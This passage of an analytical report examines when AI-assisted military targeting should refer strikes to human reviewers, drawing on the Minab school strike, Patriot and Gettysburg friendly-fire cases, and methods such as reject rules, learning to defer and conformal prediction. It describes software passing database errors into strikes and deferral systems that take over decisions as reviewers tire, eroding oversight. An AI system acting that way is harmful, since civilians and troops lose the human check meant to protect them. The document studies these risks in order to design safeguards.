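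Such a program needs the outline of each site as well as a central point. If a hospital compound is 200 metres long and the list holds only its centre, an aimpoint at either end would be about 100 metres from the listed point, and a rule that looks for matches within 50 metres would miss it. The system should also check the position the weapon is actually aimed at. In Kunduz, checking the coordinates in the original order would have found nothing wrong.

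At night, symbols on the building are a poor substitute for the list. A red cross painted on a roof may be almost invisible to a thermal camera, because the paint and the roof are at nearly the same temperature.

### The school in Minab

The no-strike list was correct in Kunduz, but nobody used it in time. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces hit a school because the records about the site were wrong.

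Cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, the first day of the campaign. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Iranian state media reported 182. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

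The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials and satellite images. These sources agree fairly well about the old data, but it is less certain who should have caught it.

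The school was on the same block as buildings of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its site had once been part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). The Washington Post (2026) found that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school's own entrances were visible from above. American records still listed the site as military. An analyst had noted the change in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the target database, according to The Decoder. The attack also hit a nearby health clinic, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026).

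A casualty limit would have offered little protection here. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 students were at the school. But as long as the records listed the school as a naval building, the American method published in 2015 would have excluded the children from the casualty estimate, however low the limit was.

The age of the record is the indicator that should have caught the error. Few buildings change use in any given year, but a long list of old records will contain many mistakes. If 2 percent of sites change between military and civilian use each year, about 13 percent will have changed at least once after seven years. A list of 1,000 targets left unchecked for that long would include roughly 130 such sites, though a few may have changed back.

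The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, and concludes that using the old data was a preventable failure. The New Arab's later report, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), says the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN reporter Cohen says senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets. If this is accurate, the indicator worked, but the commanders it was supposed to slow down overrode it.

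The strongest defence of those commanders is that they had many targets to prepare and few people to check them. That is a better excuse for a vehicle about to drive away than for a building on a list drawn up for the opening of a campaign. If a fresh check takes 30 minutes, 50 analysts could check a thousand targets in ten hours. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike violated the laws of war and was not a "blameless mistake".

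The reports differ in how much they blame the software. According to EconoTimes's account of Bloomberg's investigation, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Both can be true, since software that ranks a false record passes the error on to whoever approves the strike. Semafor adds that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. When a decision is referred because a record is old, the reviewer should therefore receive both photos and be asked what has changed. A new photo doesn't update the record unless someone compares it with the old one.

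Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian, but it still can't correct the official databases. Each flag should therefore produce two referrals, one to the commander considering the strike and one to the agency that maintains the record. Otherwise the commander may drop the target while the false entry stays in the database for the next planner.

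The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. These checks would take little effort and might well have caught a school that had been open for years. They need the same one-sided rule as heat signatures. A school on the map should trigger a review, but the lack of one should not clear the target, because public maps are often incomplete where wars happen.

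The table lists the indicators with their main failures and the referral each one supports.

| Indicator | How it fails | Referral it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained heat source | Roofs, warm ground and crowds hide people; animals and engines cause false alarms | To the operator, to look again and reopen the casualty estimate |
| Low match score | Overconfident scores pass the limit; rare targets make even high scores unreliable | To an analyst, to identify the target from other evidence |
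| Poor visibility | Conditions change between the sensor and the target | To an analyst, for every identification, whatever the score |
| Image unlike the training data | A civilian object resembles a military one in the features the software uses | To an analyst, even when the match score is high |
| New person in the scene | The person is small, or visible only briefly | To the operator, to hold fire and reopen the casualty estimate |
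| Age of the last look | People arrive in groups, faster than the average rate suggests | To the operator, for a fresh look before the strike |
| Mismatch with the planned target | The description fits many innocent objects | To whoever identified the target |
| Closeness to a protected site | The list has gaps, or holds a single point for a large site | To the engagement authority, with a legal adviser |
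| Age of the site record | Someone adds a new image without comparing it; commanders bypass the alert | To the commander considering the strike and the agency that maintains the record |

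## Friendly troops near the target

Two warm figures beside a truck might be a friendly patrol. The distance to friendly troops can be hard to measure, even though an army knows where it sent its own people. In several of the best-documented friendly-fire cases, someone treated a missing signal as evidence of an enemy.

### How forces locate their own people

Soldiers, vehicles and aircraft can carry devices that find their position by satellite and send it over a data link to a shared map. *Close Air Support* (2014), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on air attacks near friendly troops, states that buildings and enemy jamming can both degrade satellite navigation. Position reports also go out of date. In open desert, forces move so fast that friendly vehicles may replace hostile ones at a given spot soon after someone proposes the target. One device may also represent a whole squad whose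 members have spread out.

Aircraft rely mainly on identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station, ship or aircraft sends a coded challenge, and the challenged aircraft's transponder replies automatically. If no reply comes, the aircraft may be hostile, its transponder may have failed, or the challenger may have a fault or lack the right codes.

Troops can wear infrared strobes, which are visible through night-vision goggles but not to the naked eye. Thermal cameras generally don't detect the flashes, because they work at much longer wavelengths, and goggles detect them only within a limited range.

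The remaining method is voice contact with a controller on the ground. Unlike a beacon, a controller can answer the crew's questions. But buildings and dense forest block radio signals, and a spoken report is only as accurate as the speaker's knowledge of where everyone is.

As with heat sources, receiving a signal is much better evidence than not receiving one. A valid reply to an encrypted challenge should normally stop an attack. If there is no reply, the system should only refer the case to someone who has other evidence.

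### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an IFF challenge, received no reply, and fired in self-defence.

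The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The board found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. It thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show, although ground crew had checked the system before engine start. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with a fuller picture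 of the airspace would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command blamed the transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes. The British finding is more useful for designing a threshold, because some transponders will always fail and the rules have to allow for that.

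In another incident, a Patriot battery misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In a third, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in the war, with eight successes and one probable success. Its operating procedure was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same 30 days. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects in the air at 4,000 to one. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18 percent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two out of 11.

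At that ratio, a missing reply is very weak grounds for treating an object as a missile. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer an IFF challenge and enemy missiles never answer. There will then be 40 silent friendly aircraft for every silent missile. The missing reply raises the odds of a missile 100-fold, but the object is still far more likely to be friendly. The rest of the evidence has to come from speed, height and direction, and criteria that a landing aircraft can meet won't add much.

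The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the armed forces to repair the IFF system, which they had already seen perform poorly in many exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army later modified Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for every aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered every type of transponder failure. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

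More operator control helps only if operators can use it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft. If the screen shows an incoming missile and an officer with that training has a minute to decide, the officer will probably accept what the screen shows.

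### The strobes at Arghandab

On the night of June 9, 2014, American and Afghan troops came under fire near Arghandab, in southern Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that some of the soldiers moved to higher ground without telling their commander. The commander and the air controller then mistook their muzzle flashes for the enemy's, and an American B-1 bomber dropped two bombs on their position. Five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier died.

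The soldiers were wearing infrared strobes. Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident* reports that the controller told the bomber's crew more than once that all friendly forces had strobes, and the crew assured the controller that it could identify them. But the aircraft's targeting pod, which carries its main camera, couldn't detect strobes. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the crew also searched with night-vision goggles, which could detect them, but the bomber was flying too high for the goggles to work. When the crew saw no strobes, everyone concluded that the people on the ridge were the enemy.

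The pod couldn't detect strobes, so seeing none gave the crew no information about whether the people on the ridge were friendly. If the chance that they were friendly was 50 percent beforehand, it should have stayed at 50 percent. The crew reasoned as though it had a sensor that could detect strobes. With one that picks up nine strobes in ten, seeing none would have lowered the chance to about 9 percent.

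Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, who led the investigation, concluded that the deaths could have been avoided if the team had understood its equipment, used standard tactics and communicated effectively. Software could help crews understand the equipment. A targeting system could store which markers each sensor can detect and at what range, and display "this sensor cannot detect strobes" where the crew would otherwise see an unmarked figure. *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) reports that the limitation is not unique to the B-1, so the stored information would have to cover every aircraft that carries the pod.

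### A cruiser in the Red Sea and the losses of 2026

In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American Super Hornet jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit the first jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane length or two behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the ships that night.

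The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's crew labelled the jets "unknown" because it believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had been failing for weeks. But the sailors on watch didn't know that the IFF wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. So they had no reason to discount a missing reply.

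A human, the ship's captain, decided to fire. Investigators judged the decision wrong on the information available, but they also found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the team in the command centre couldn't help. Even after someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the automated system that runs these ships' air defences, and found that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

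An escalation threshold could have depended partly on whether the IFF system was working. If the interrogator or data link failed, the software would stop treating a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile, warn everyone on watch, and refer any proposal to fire on an unidentified aircraft to a human. Referral would take time that a ship under missile attack may not have. Here, though, the faults had begun weeks before the shooting, so raising the alarm earlier would have had little downside.

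Less is known about the losses of 2026. On the night of March 1, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports, unconfirmed by Central Command, suggesting that a Kuwaiti fighter responding to Iranian drones shot them down. No findings appear to be public. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on December 4 after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. It is too early to say whether automation contributed to any of these losses.

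### Danger close

Armed forces already have a threshold for escalating decisions about strikes near their own troops. American doctrine calls a strike "danger close" if it would expose friendly troops to more than a 0.1 percent chance of incapacitation. The distance at which a strike reaches that risk varies with the weapon, the terrain and how the aircraft delivers the attack.

A danger-close strike may go ahead only if the ground commander whom the aircraft are supporting accepts the risk. The commander does so by passing his or her initials to the aircraft through the controller. This referral works well because it goes to someone who is already on the radio, should know best where the troops are, and answers for their lives. It takes seconds, while a casualty referral to a distant headquarters could take hours. Troops often call for air support because the enemy is close, so prohibiting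 such strikes outright could get them killed.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold the ground commander responsible for the result, but only if the aircrew has passed on all relevant information and knows which target is correct. Software that takes over part of the aircrew's work should have to meet the same condition. At Arghandab, the relevant information would have included the fact that the pod couldn't detect strobes.

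An automated version would need the position of every friendly unit, the likely error in that position and the time of the last report. The friendly units should include drone operators and their supervisors if they are near the target. The system would also need the likely error in the target's position, the danger-close distance for the chosen weapon and a working link to the right commander. The commander's initials prove that he or she accepted a risk but not that he or she understood it, so the record should also let an investigator see the map as the commander saw it, with the age of each position and a list of any equipment that was out of order.

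Distance rules work poorly in cities. The Joint Chiefs cite historical studies in which the two sides were less than 50 metres apart in 90 percent of urban engagements. At that range, a danger-close trigger would go off for almost every strike, and a commander who gives initials 30 times a day may stop asking questions. In a city, the referral should therefore highlight whatever is unusual about the case, such as a squad that has missed its last two reports. It could also flag an attack that runs towards friendly troops. The Joint Chiefs prefer attacks parallel to the friendly line because a weapon that falls short or long is then less likely to land on it.

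### A trigger distance that grows

A fixed distance assumes that the troops are where the map shows them. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to consider late and missing information when they assess risk, and software can build this into the trigger distance:

trigger distance = danger-close distance + position errors + spread of the unit + speed × (age of report + time to impact)

In a hypothetical case, the danger-close distance is 200 metres. The squad's reported position may be off by 20 metres and the target's by 10. Members of the squad may be up to 50 metres from the soldier who carries the tracking device. These distances add up to 280 metres. The weapon takes 30 seconds to arrive, and the squad could be moving straight towards the target, on foot at 1.5 metres a second or in vehicles at 10.

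| Age of last report | Trigger distance, on foot | Trigger distance, in vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 340 m | 680 m |
| 2 minutes | 505 m | 1,780 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,225 m | 6,580 m |

If a friendly squad's last reported position is 600 metres from the target, a strike needs no referral when the squad is on foot and reported two minutes ago. The strike must be referred to a human when the report is ten minutes old, or when the squad has vehicles, even if it reported ten seconds ago.

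For troops on foot, the age of a position report matters far more than the accuracy of the device. Halving both position errors would shorten the trigger distance by only 15 metres, while replacing a ten-minute-old report with a one-minute-old report would shorten it by 810 metres. An army with a limited budget would do better to buy more frequent reports than more precise ones.

The Joint Chiefs usually state a target's horizontal error as a radius with a 90 percent chance of containing the target, which leaves one target in ten outside it. That standard is much looser than the danger-close limit of one in 1,000. If the errors follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, a radius that leaves out only one target in 1,000 is about 1.7 times as large, so the 30 metres of position error in the example would become 52.

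The formula also has to run again just before release. If the commander takes two minutes to answer, a squad on foot may have walked another 180 metres, and the approval would be based on outdated positions. If a unit stays silent for an hour, the trigger distance exceeds five kilometres, which could delay every strike in a district. The system should prompt someone to call the unit as soon as a report is late, even if no strike has been proposed. A river or wall that the unit can't cross could also limit the distance.

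None of this would have been enough at Arghandab if the only tracking device had stayed with the main group. The soldiers on the ridge were about 150 metres from the main group, three times the spread assumed in the example. Small teams that separate from their unit need their own devices or a firm rule that they report by voice before they move.

### When protecting civilians endangers troops

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that restrictions based on a collateral damage estimate can put friendly troops at greater risk. For example, a smaller warhead might not stop the enemy fire, and waiting for a street to clear leaves a squad under attack for longer.

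The two sets of rules also start from very different levels of risk. A commander must personally accept any risk to a soldier above 0.1 percent. A strike rated "low" can carry almost a 10 percent risk of serious injury for a civilian just outside the hazard area. The two measures aren't exactly comparable, so the real gap may be smaller than a factor of 100. But a civilian can face a risk that would require a commander's initials if a soldier faced it, and no one has to accept that risk on the civilian's behalf.

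When friendly troops are near the target, software can lay out the options but shouldn't choose between them. For example, a squad might be pinned down beside a row of houses. Attacking at once with a large weapon would cause an expected four civilian casualties and 0.1 among the soldiers. Waiting for a smaller weapon would reduce the expected civilian casualties to 0.5 but raise the soldiers' to 0.6. A program that ranks the options by a single score needs a value for how many civilian casualties equal one casualty among the soldiers. If that value is above seven, the program recommends the large weapon. The law of war doesn't set the value, so a person with the authority to make the choice has to make it.

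The ground commander is the best person to decide, within limits that a higher commander has set beforehand. The Joint Chiefs already leave the ground commander to weigh the benefits and risks of an air attack. That commander knows whether the squad can pull back or take cover, which might remove the need for either weapon. But he or she is also understandably biased towards the soldiers on the radio, and the families in the houses have nobody to speak for them. A higher commander, with legal advice and no one under fire at that moment, should therefore state before the operation how much extra risk troops should accept to spare civilians, and which cases must go up the chain. The referral should show the forecasts for troops and civilians side by side, so that neither group's risk is hidden in a total.

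Troops under direct attack can't wait for a headquarters, so these limits need an exception for self-defence. But the Patriot battery that killed the Tornado's crew fired under such an exception, so the exception should still require any check there is time for. A battery crew with a minute to decide could spend the first 20 seconds watching whether the track changes course and asking the neighbouring battery what its screen shows.

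## Turning indicators into a threshold

Someone has to set the match score, record age or distance to a friendly squad at which the system must refer a decision to a human. The law or the chain of command sets this threshold for some indicators, so a match with the no-strike list always goes to a commander. For indicators that measure doubt, a short calculation gives a starting point.

### The basic rule

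Let p be the chance that a proposed strike is wrongful, either because the target identification is wrong or because the civilian harm would be excessive. L is the loss if a wrongful strike goes ahead, r is the share of wrongful strikes that a reviewer would stop, and c is the loss from holding one review, including any danger to troops waiting for it.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − r) × L + c, because the reviewer misses some errors and the review has its own cost. Comparing the two gives the rule:

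refer when p × r × L > c

The threshold for p is therefore c ÷ (r × L). If L = 1,000 and c = 1, a wrongful strike is as bad as 1,000 reviews. If reviewers stop half of the wrongful strikes (r = 0.5), the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2 percent. The drone's match score of 0.9 is far too low to skip a review. Even if perfectly calibrated, it would leave a 10 percent chance of error, 50 times the threshold.

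It takes a lot of evidence to show that p is below 0.2 percent. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. After 100 tests without a mistake, the error rate could still be 3 percent, and engineers would need about 1,500 such tests to lower that upper limit to 0.2 percent. A new system in a new area will rarely have such a record, so its operators should start by referring nearly every decision to a human.

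### Weak reviewers seem to justify fewer reviews

If reviewers stop only one wrongful strike in ten, the threshold rises from 0.2 percent to 1 percent. The rule would then refer a strike with a 0.5 percent chance of being wrongful to a careful reviewer but not to a careless one. If reviewers approve everything, r is zero and the rule never refers anything. A command that overworks its reviewers could then use the formula to justify removing them.

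The arithmetic is correct, because a useless review wastes time. But the formula compares only striking with a review and striking without one, and a commander can also drop the proposal. Suppose a lawful strike is worth 50 on the same scale, and reviewers approve every lawful strike. The best choice then depends on p as follows.

| Wrongful strikes the reviewer stops | Strike without review | Refer | Drop |
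|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | p below 0.2% | 0.2% to 8.9% | above 8.9% |
| 10% | p below 1% | 1% to 5.2% | above 5.2% |

A strike with a 7 percent chance of being wrongful could be referred to careful reviewers, but if the reviewers are weak, it should not go ahead at all. With weak reviewers, though, the formula also lets more low-risk strikes through without review. A command can prevent this by fixing r at the level it requires, say 0.5, and testing its reviewers against that level. If they fall short, it should relieve them, train them or cut the number of strikes, and leave the threshold unchanged.

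### Chow's reject rule

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is older than modern AI. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked on it for character recognition in the 1950s and published a general account in 1970. His rule has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each label.
2. Choose the most probable label.
3. Accept it only if its probability is above 1 − d, where d is the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error.

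*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two labels and d = 0.2. The machine outputs "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, outputs "no" if it is below 0.2, and makes no decision in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 give the same result because both are above 0.8.

Chow's rule minimizes expected loss if the probabilities are exactly right, every error carries the same loss, and declining to decide carries a fixed loss. It is the same as the basic rule with a perfect reviewer. If declining carries a loss of c = 1 and an error carries a loss of L = 1,000, the machine's probability of being correct would need to be above 99.9 percent for it to decide without a human.

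Some targeting errors do more harm than others, so the limits for dismissing and attacking without review have to differ. Suppose attacking a civilian truck counts as a loss of 1,000, passing over a military one as 50, and referring a truck to a human as 1. Software could then dismiss a truck without review when the chance that it is military is below 2 percent, but could attack without review only when the chance that it is civilian is below 0.1 percent.

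The exact probabilities are also usually unknown in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that they are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks, the kind of software that recognises images. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single limit is no longer the best when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate limit for each class. A targeting system might need a stricter limit for trucks, which have many civilian lookalikes, than for mobile radars.

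Chow also found that declining more cases brings diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that declining the first cases removes the most errors, and each further step removes fewer. Referring the most doubtful tenth of proposals is therefore likely to prevent more harm than referring the next tenth.

Engineers still use versions of the rule. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) automates a decision only when confidence exceeds one minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested whether language models can apply such a rule to their own answers. The models differed substantially in how readily they escalated, although further training on worked reasoning brought one close to the best possible choices. If a military system relied on a language model to judge when to refer a decision, a software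 update could change the number of referrals without anyone changing the threshold.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule does not depend on who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, included the reviewer in the calculation and called this learning to defer. They describe a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising an unpigmented form of melanoma. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. They proved that learning to defer reduces to the older approach when the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

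Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the idea into a simple way to train a classifier:

1. Collect cases with both the correct label and the label a human expert gave.
2. Add one more output to the classifier, meaning "defer".
3. In training, reward the correct label on every case, and also reward "defer" on the cases the expert got right.
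4. In use, defer whenever that output scores at least as high as every label.

The method is guaranteed to be consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training produces the best possible rule. That rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. The guarantee also requires the training cases to be independent samples of the conditions in which the system will work. Real models have limited flexibility, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the method lacks a stronger guarantee, so training may not find a setting that divides the work perfectly even if the limited model has one.

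A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72 percent in the late morning. The paper's system learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over time and tracks the reviewer's recent results. It beat a fixed rule by roughly one to three and a half percentage points on an image task with simulated reviewers, whose accuracy followed the records of three real people. When the researchers replayed those people's answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could not be distinguished from chance.

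When a reviewer tires, this system sends them fewer cases and decides more itself. Mou and colleagues warn that this can weaken human oversight if the model is wrong. In a strike queue, it would reproduce the basic rule's perverse result each day as reviewers tired. A supervisor could instead use the same fatigue information to decide when to replace a reviewer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes another design, which sets upper and lower limits on the human workload. The lower limit would keep a system from gradually taking over all the decisions.

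Learning to defer sends each case to the software or a human reviewer, whichever is more accurate, but rules of engagement reserve some targeting decisions for a particular commander however accurate the software is. Training also requires knowing which of the reviewers' decisions were right, but when a reviewer refuses a strike on a truck and the truck drives off, usually nobody finds out what it was carrying. A learned rule may therefore add referrals, but it shouldn't cancel any that the law or a commander requires.

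### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list of plausible ones, and the length of the list shows how unsure the classifier is. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the method in four steps. With invented numbers and a target of 90 percent, they are:

1. Take 99 images that the classifier has never seen and whose true labels someone has established.
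2. For each image, subtract the classifier's score for the true label from one. A high result means the classifier did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, list every label that scores at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

An image that scores 0.9 for "military" and 0.1 for "civilian" gets a list containing only "military", while one that scores 0.6 and 0.4 gets a list containing both labels. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses such lists in a referral rule for groups of language models. The models act when the list has one answer and otherwise refer the case to a person. *Careful Judge* (2026) similarly sends ambiguous cases to human review.

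The list is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90 percent of the time, on average. This holds even for a bad classifier, which produces longer lists. The guarantee requires the new images to come from the same source as the 99, meaning that shuffling old and new together would make no statistical difference.

The 90 percent applies to all the targets the system examines, including those it refers to a human, so more than 10 percent of the strikes without a referral could have the wrong target. An officer could easily miss this. Suppose the system examines 1,000 trucks using two possible labels. It gives 600 trucks one label and refers the other 400 because it gives them both. The true label is missing from about 100 lists. A list with both labels can't be wrong, so all 100 errors are among the 600 trucks that nobody reviews, an error rate of about 17 percent.

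A stricter target reduces these errors but needs more data. For the basic rule's target of 0.2 percent, the method needs at least 499 test images. With fewer, it lists every label every time. With exactly 499, the limit depends only on the one image the classifier handled worst.

The guarantee also fails if the system keeps looking until only one label is left on the list. *From Debate to Decision* found that in about 82 percent of the cases where its models agreed on a wrong answer, the list still had more than one label, so a referral would have caught them. But it offers no guarantee when the models stop as soon as the list shrinks to one label. A drone that circles a truck until the list contains only "military" is stopping in the same way, and each additional look gives it another chance to be wrong.

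It is also unclear how a reviewer should use a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the list doesn't show which of its labels is more credible, and that some published applications misread the average guarantee as a statement about the individual case. A reviewer who receives "military or civilian" learns only that the software can't distinguish the two, so the referral also needs to include the images and the intelligence.

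### Why wartime data break the guarantees

All these methods depend on new cases resembling old ones, but in war the enemy changes its vehicles and habits, civilians flee, and the front moves.

A change in the mix of targets is enough to break the conformal guarantee, even if every truck looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this by changing the proportions of diagnoses in a test set. As an invented military example, suppose the lists contain the true label for 98 percent of military trucks and 82 percent of civilian ones. If half the trucks are military, the average is 90 percent and the system meets its required rate. In a town where only one truck in 100 is military, the average drops to about 82 percent, and nearly all the errors involve civilian trucks.

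An average can also hide poor performance on the hardest cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test in which a tenth of the images came from an unfamiliar source. Standard lists reached 90 percent overall but fell below that on the images the classifier was least reliable on, where an operator most needs the warning.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the classifier's own guesses on new, unlabelled images to adjust the limit. In tests on standard image collections, this restored some of the lost reliability but made the lists longer. In targeting, longer lists mean more referrals, so a unit that moves into a new area should plan for extra reviewers.

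Errors in war also come in groups. One outdated database can put dozens of false targets on the same day's list, as the records behind the Minab strike suggest. A system could keep its average error rate within the limit over a year and still make most of its errors in one morning. When a reviewer finds a false record, the system should refer every waiting proposal that drew on the same source to a human.

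### Combining several indicators

The simplest way to combine several indicators is a weighted sum, which adds points for each warning and refers the case to a human if the total exceeds a limit. Suppose two unexplained people near a target truck add 40 points, an old site record adds 20, and the limit is 50. The total of 60 triggers a referral. But if the designers also subtract up to 30 points for a valuable target, the same scene can score 30 when intelligence places a senior commander in the truck, and no human reviews the case. The target's value doesn't make the two people less likely to be civilians, so it shouldn't affect whether the case is referred. The reviewer should consider it after referral, because it may affect whether the strike is lawful.

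Weighted sums can fail in the same way without any subtraction. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores human control of cyber weapons on five components, including whether a person can override the weapon. Nayak and colleagues point out that a system with perfect marks on four components and 0.60 on override would score 0.88 and pass their limit of 0.875, although their standard for override is about 0.93. They therefore require checking each component as well as the total.

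An "any one trigger" rule refers the case when a single indicator crosses its limit, so nothing can cancel a warning. The drawback is the number of false alarms. If five independent triggers each go off for 4 percent of harmless cases, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.96⁵ = 0.18

The rule refers about 18 percent of harmless cases. If the triggers tend to go off together, as they might in fog, the share is lower and could fall to 4 percent. Requiring two triggers out of five would cut the 18 percent to about 1.5 percent, but this would be dangerous. In Kunduz, the match with the no-strike list should have been enough by itself to refer the decision to a human.

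Two sensors that agree can also create false confidence. Suppose a thermal camera and a radar each produce a conformal list that omits the true label 5 percent of the time, and the software keeps only the labels on both lists. The resulting list is shorter and looks more certain, but it may omit the true label up to 10 percent of the time because the error rates can add up. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) proves the general case.

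The best arrangement is probably a mixture of mandatory referrals and a threshold. Friendly troops, protected sites and limits on authority should each trigger a referral on its own. Match scores, visibility and the age of the data can feed into one estimate of p, which the basic rule then compares with its threshold. That estimate may add referrals but never remove a mandatory one.

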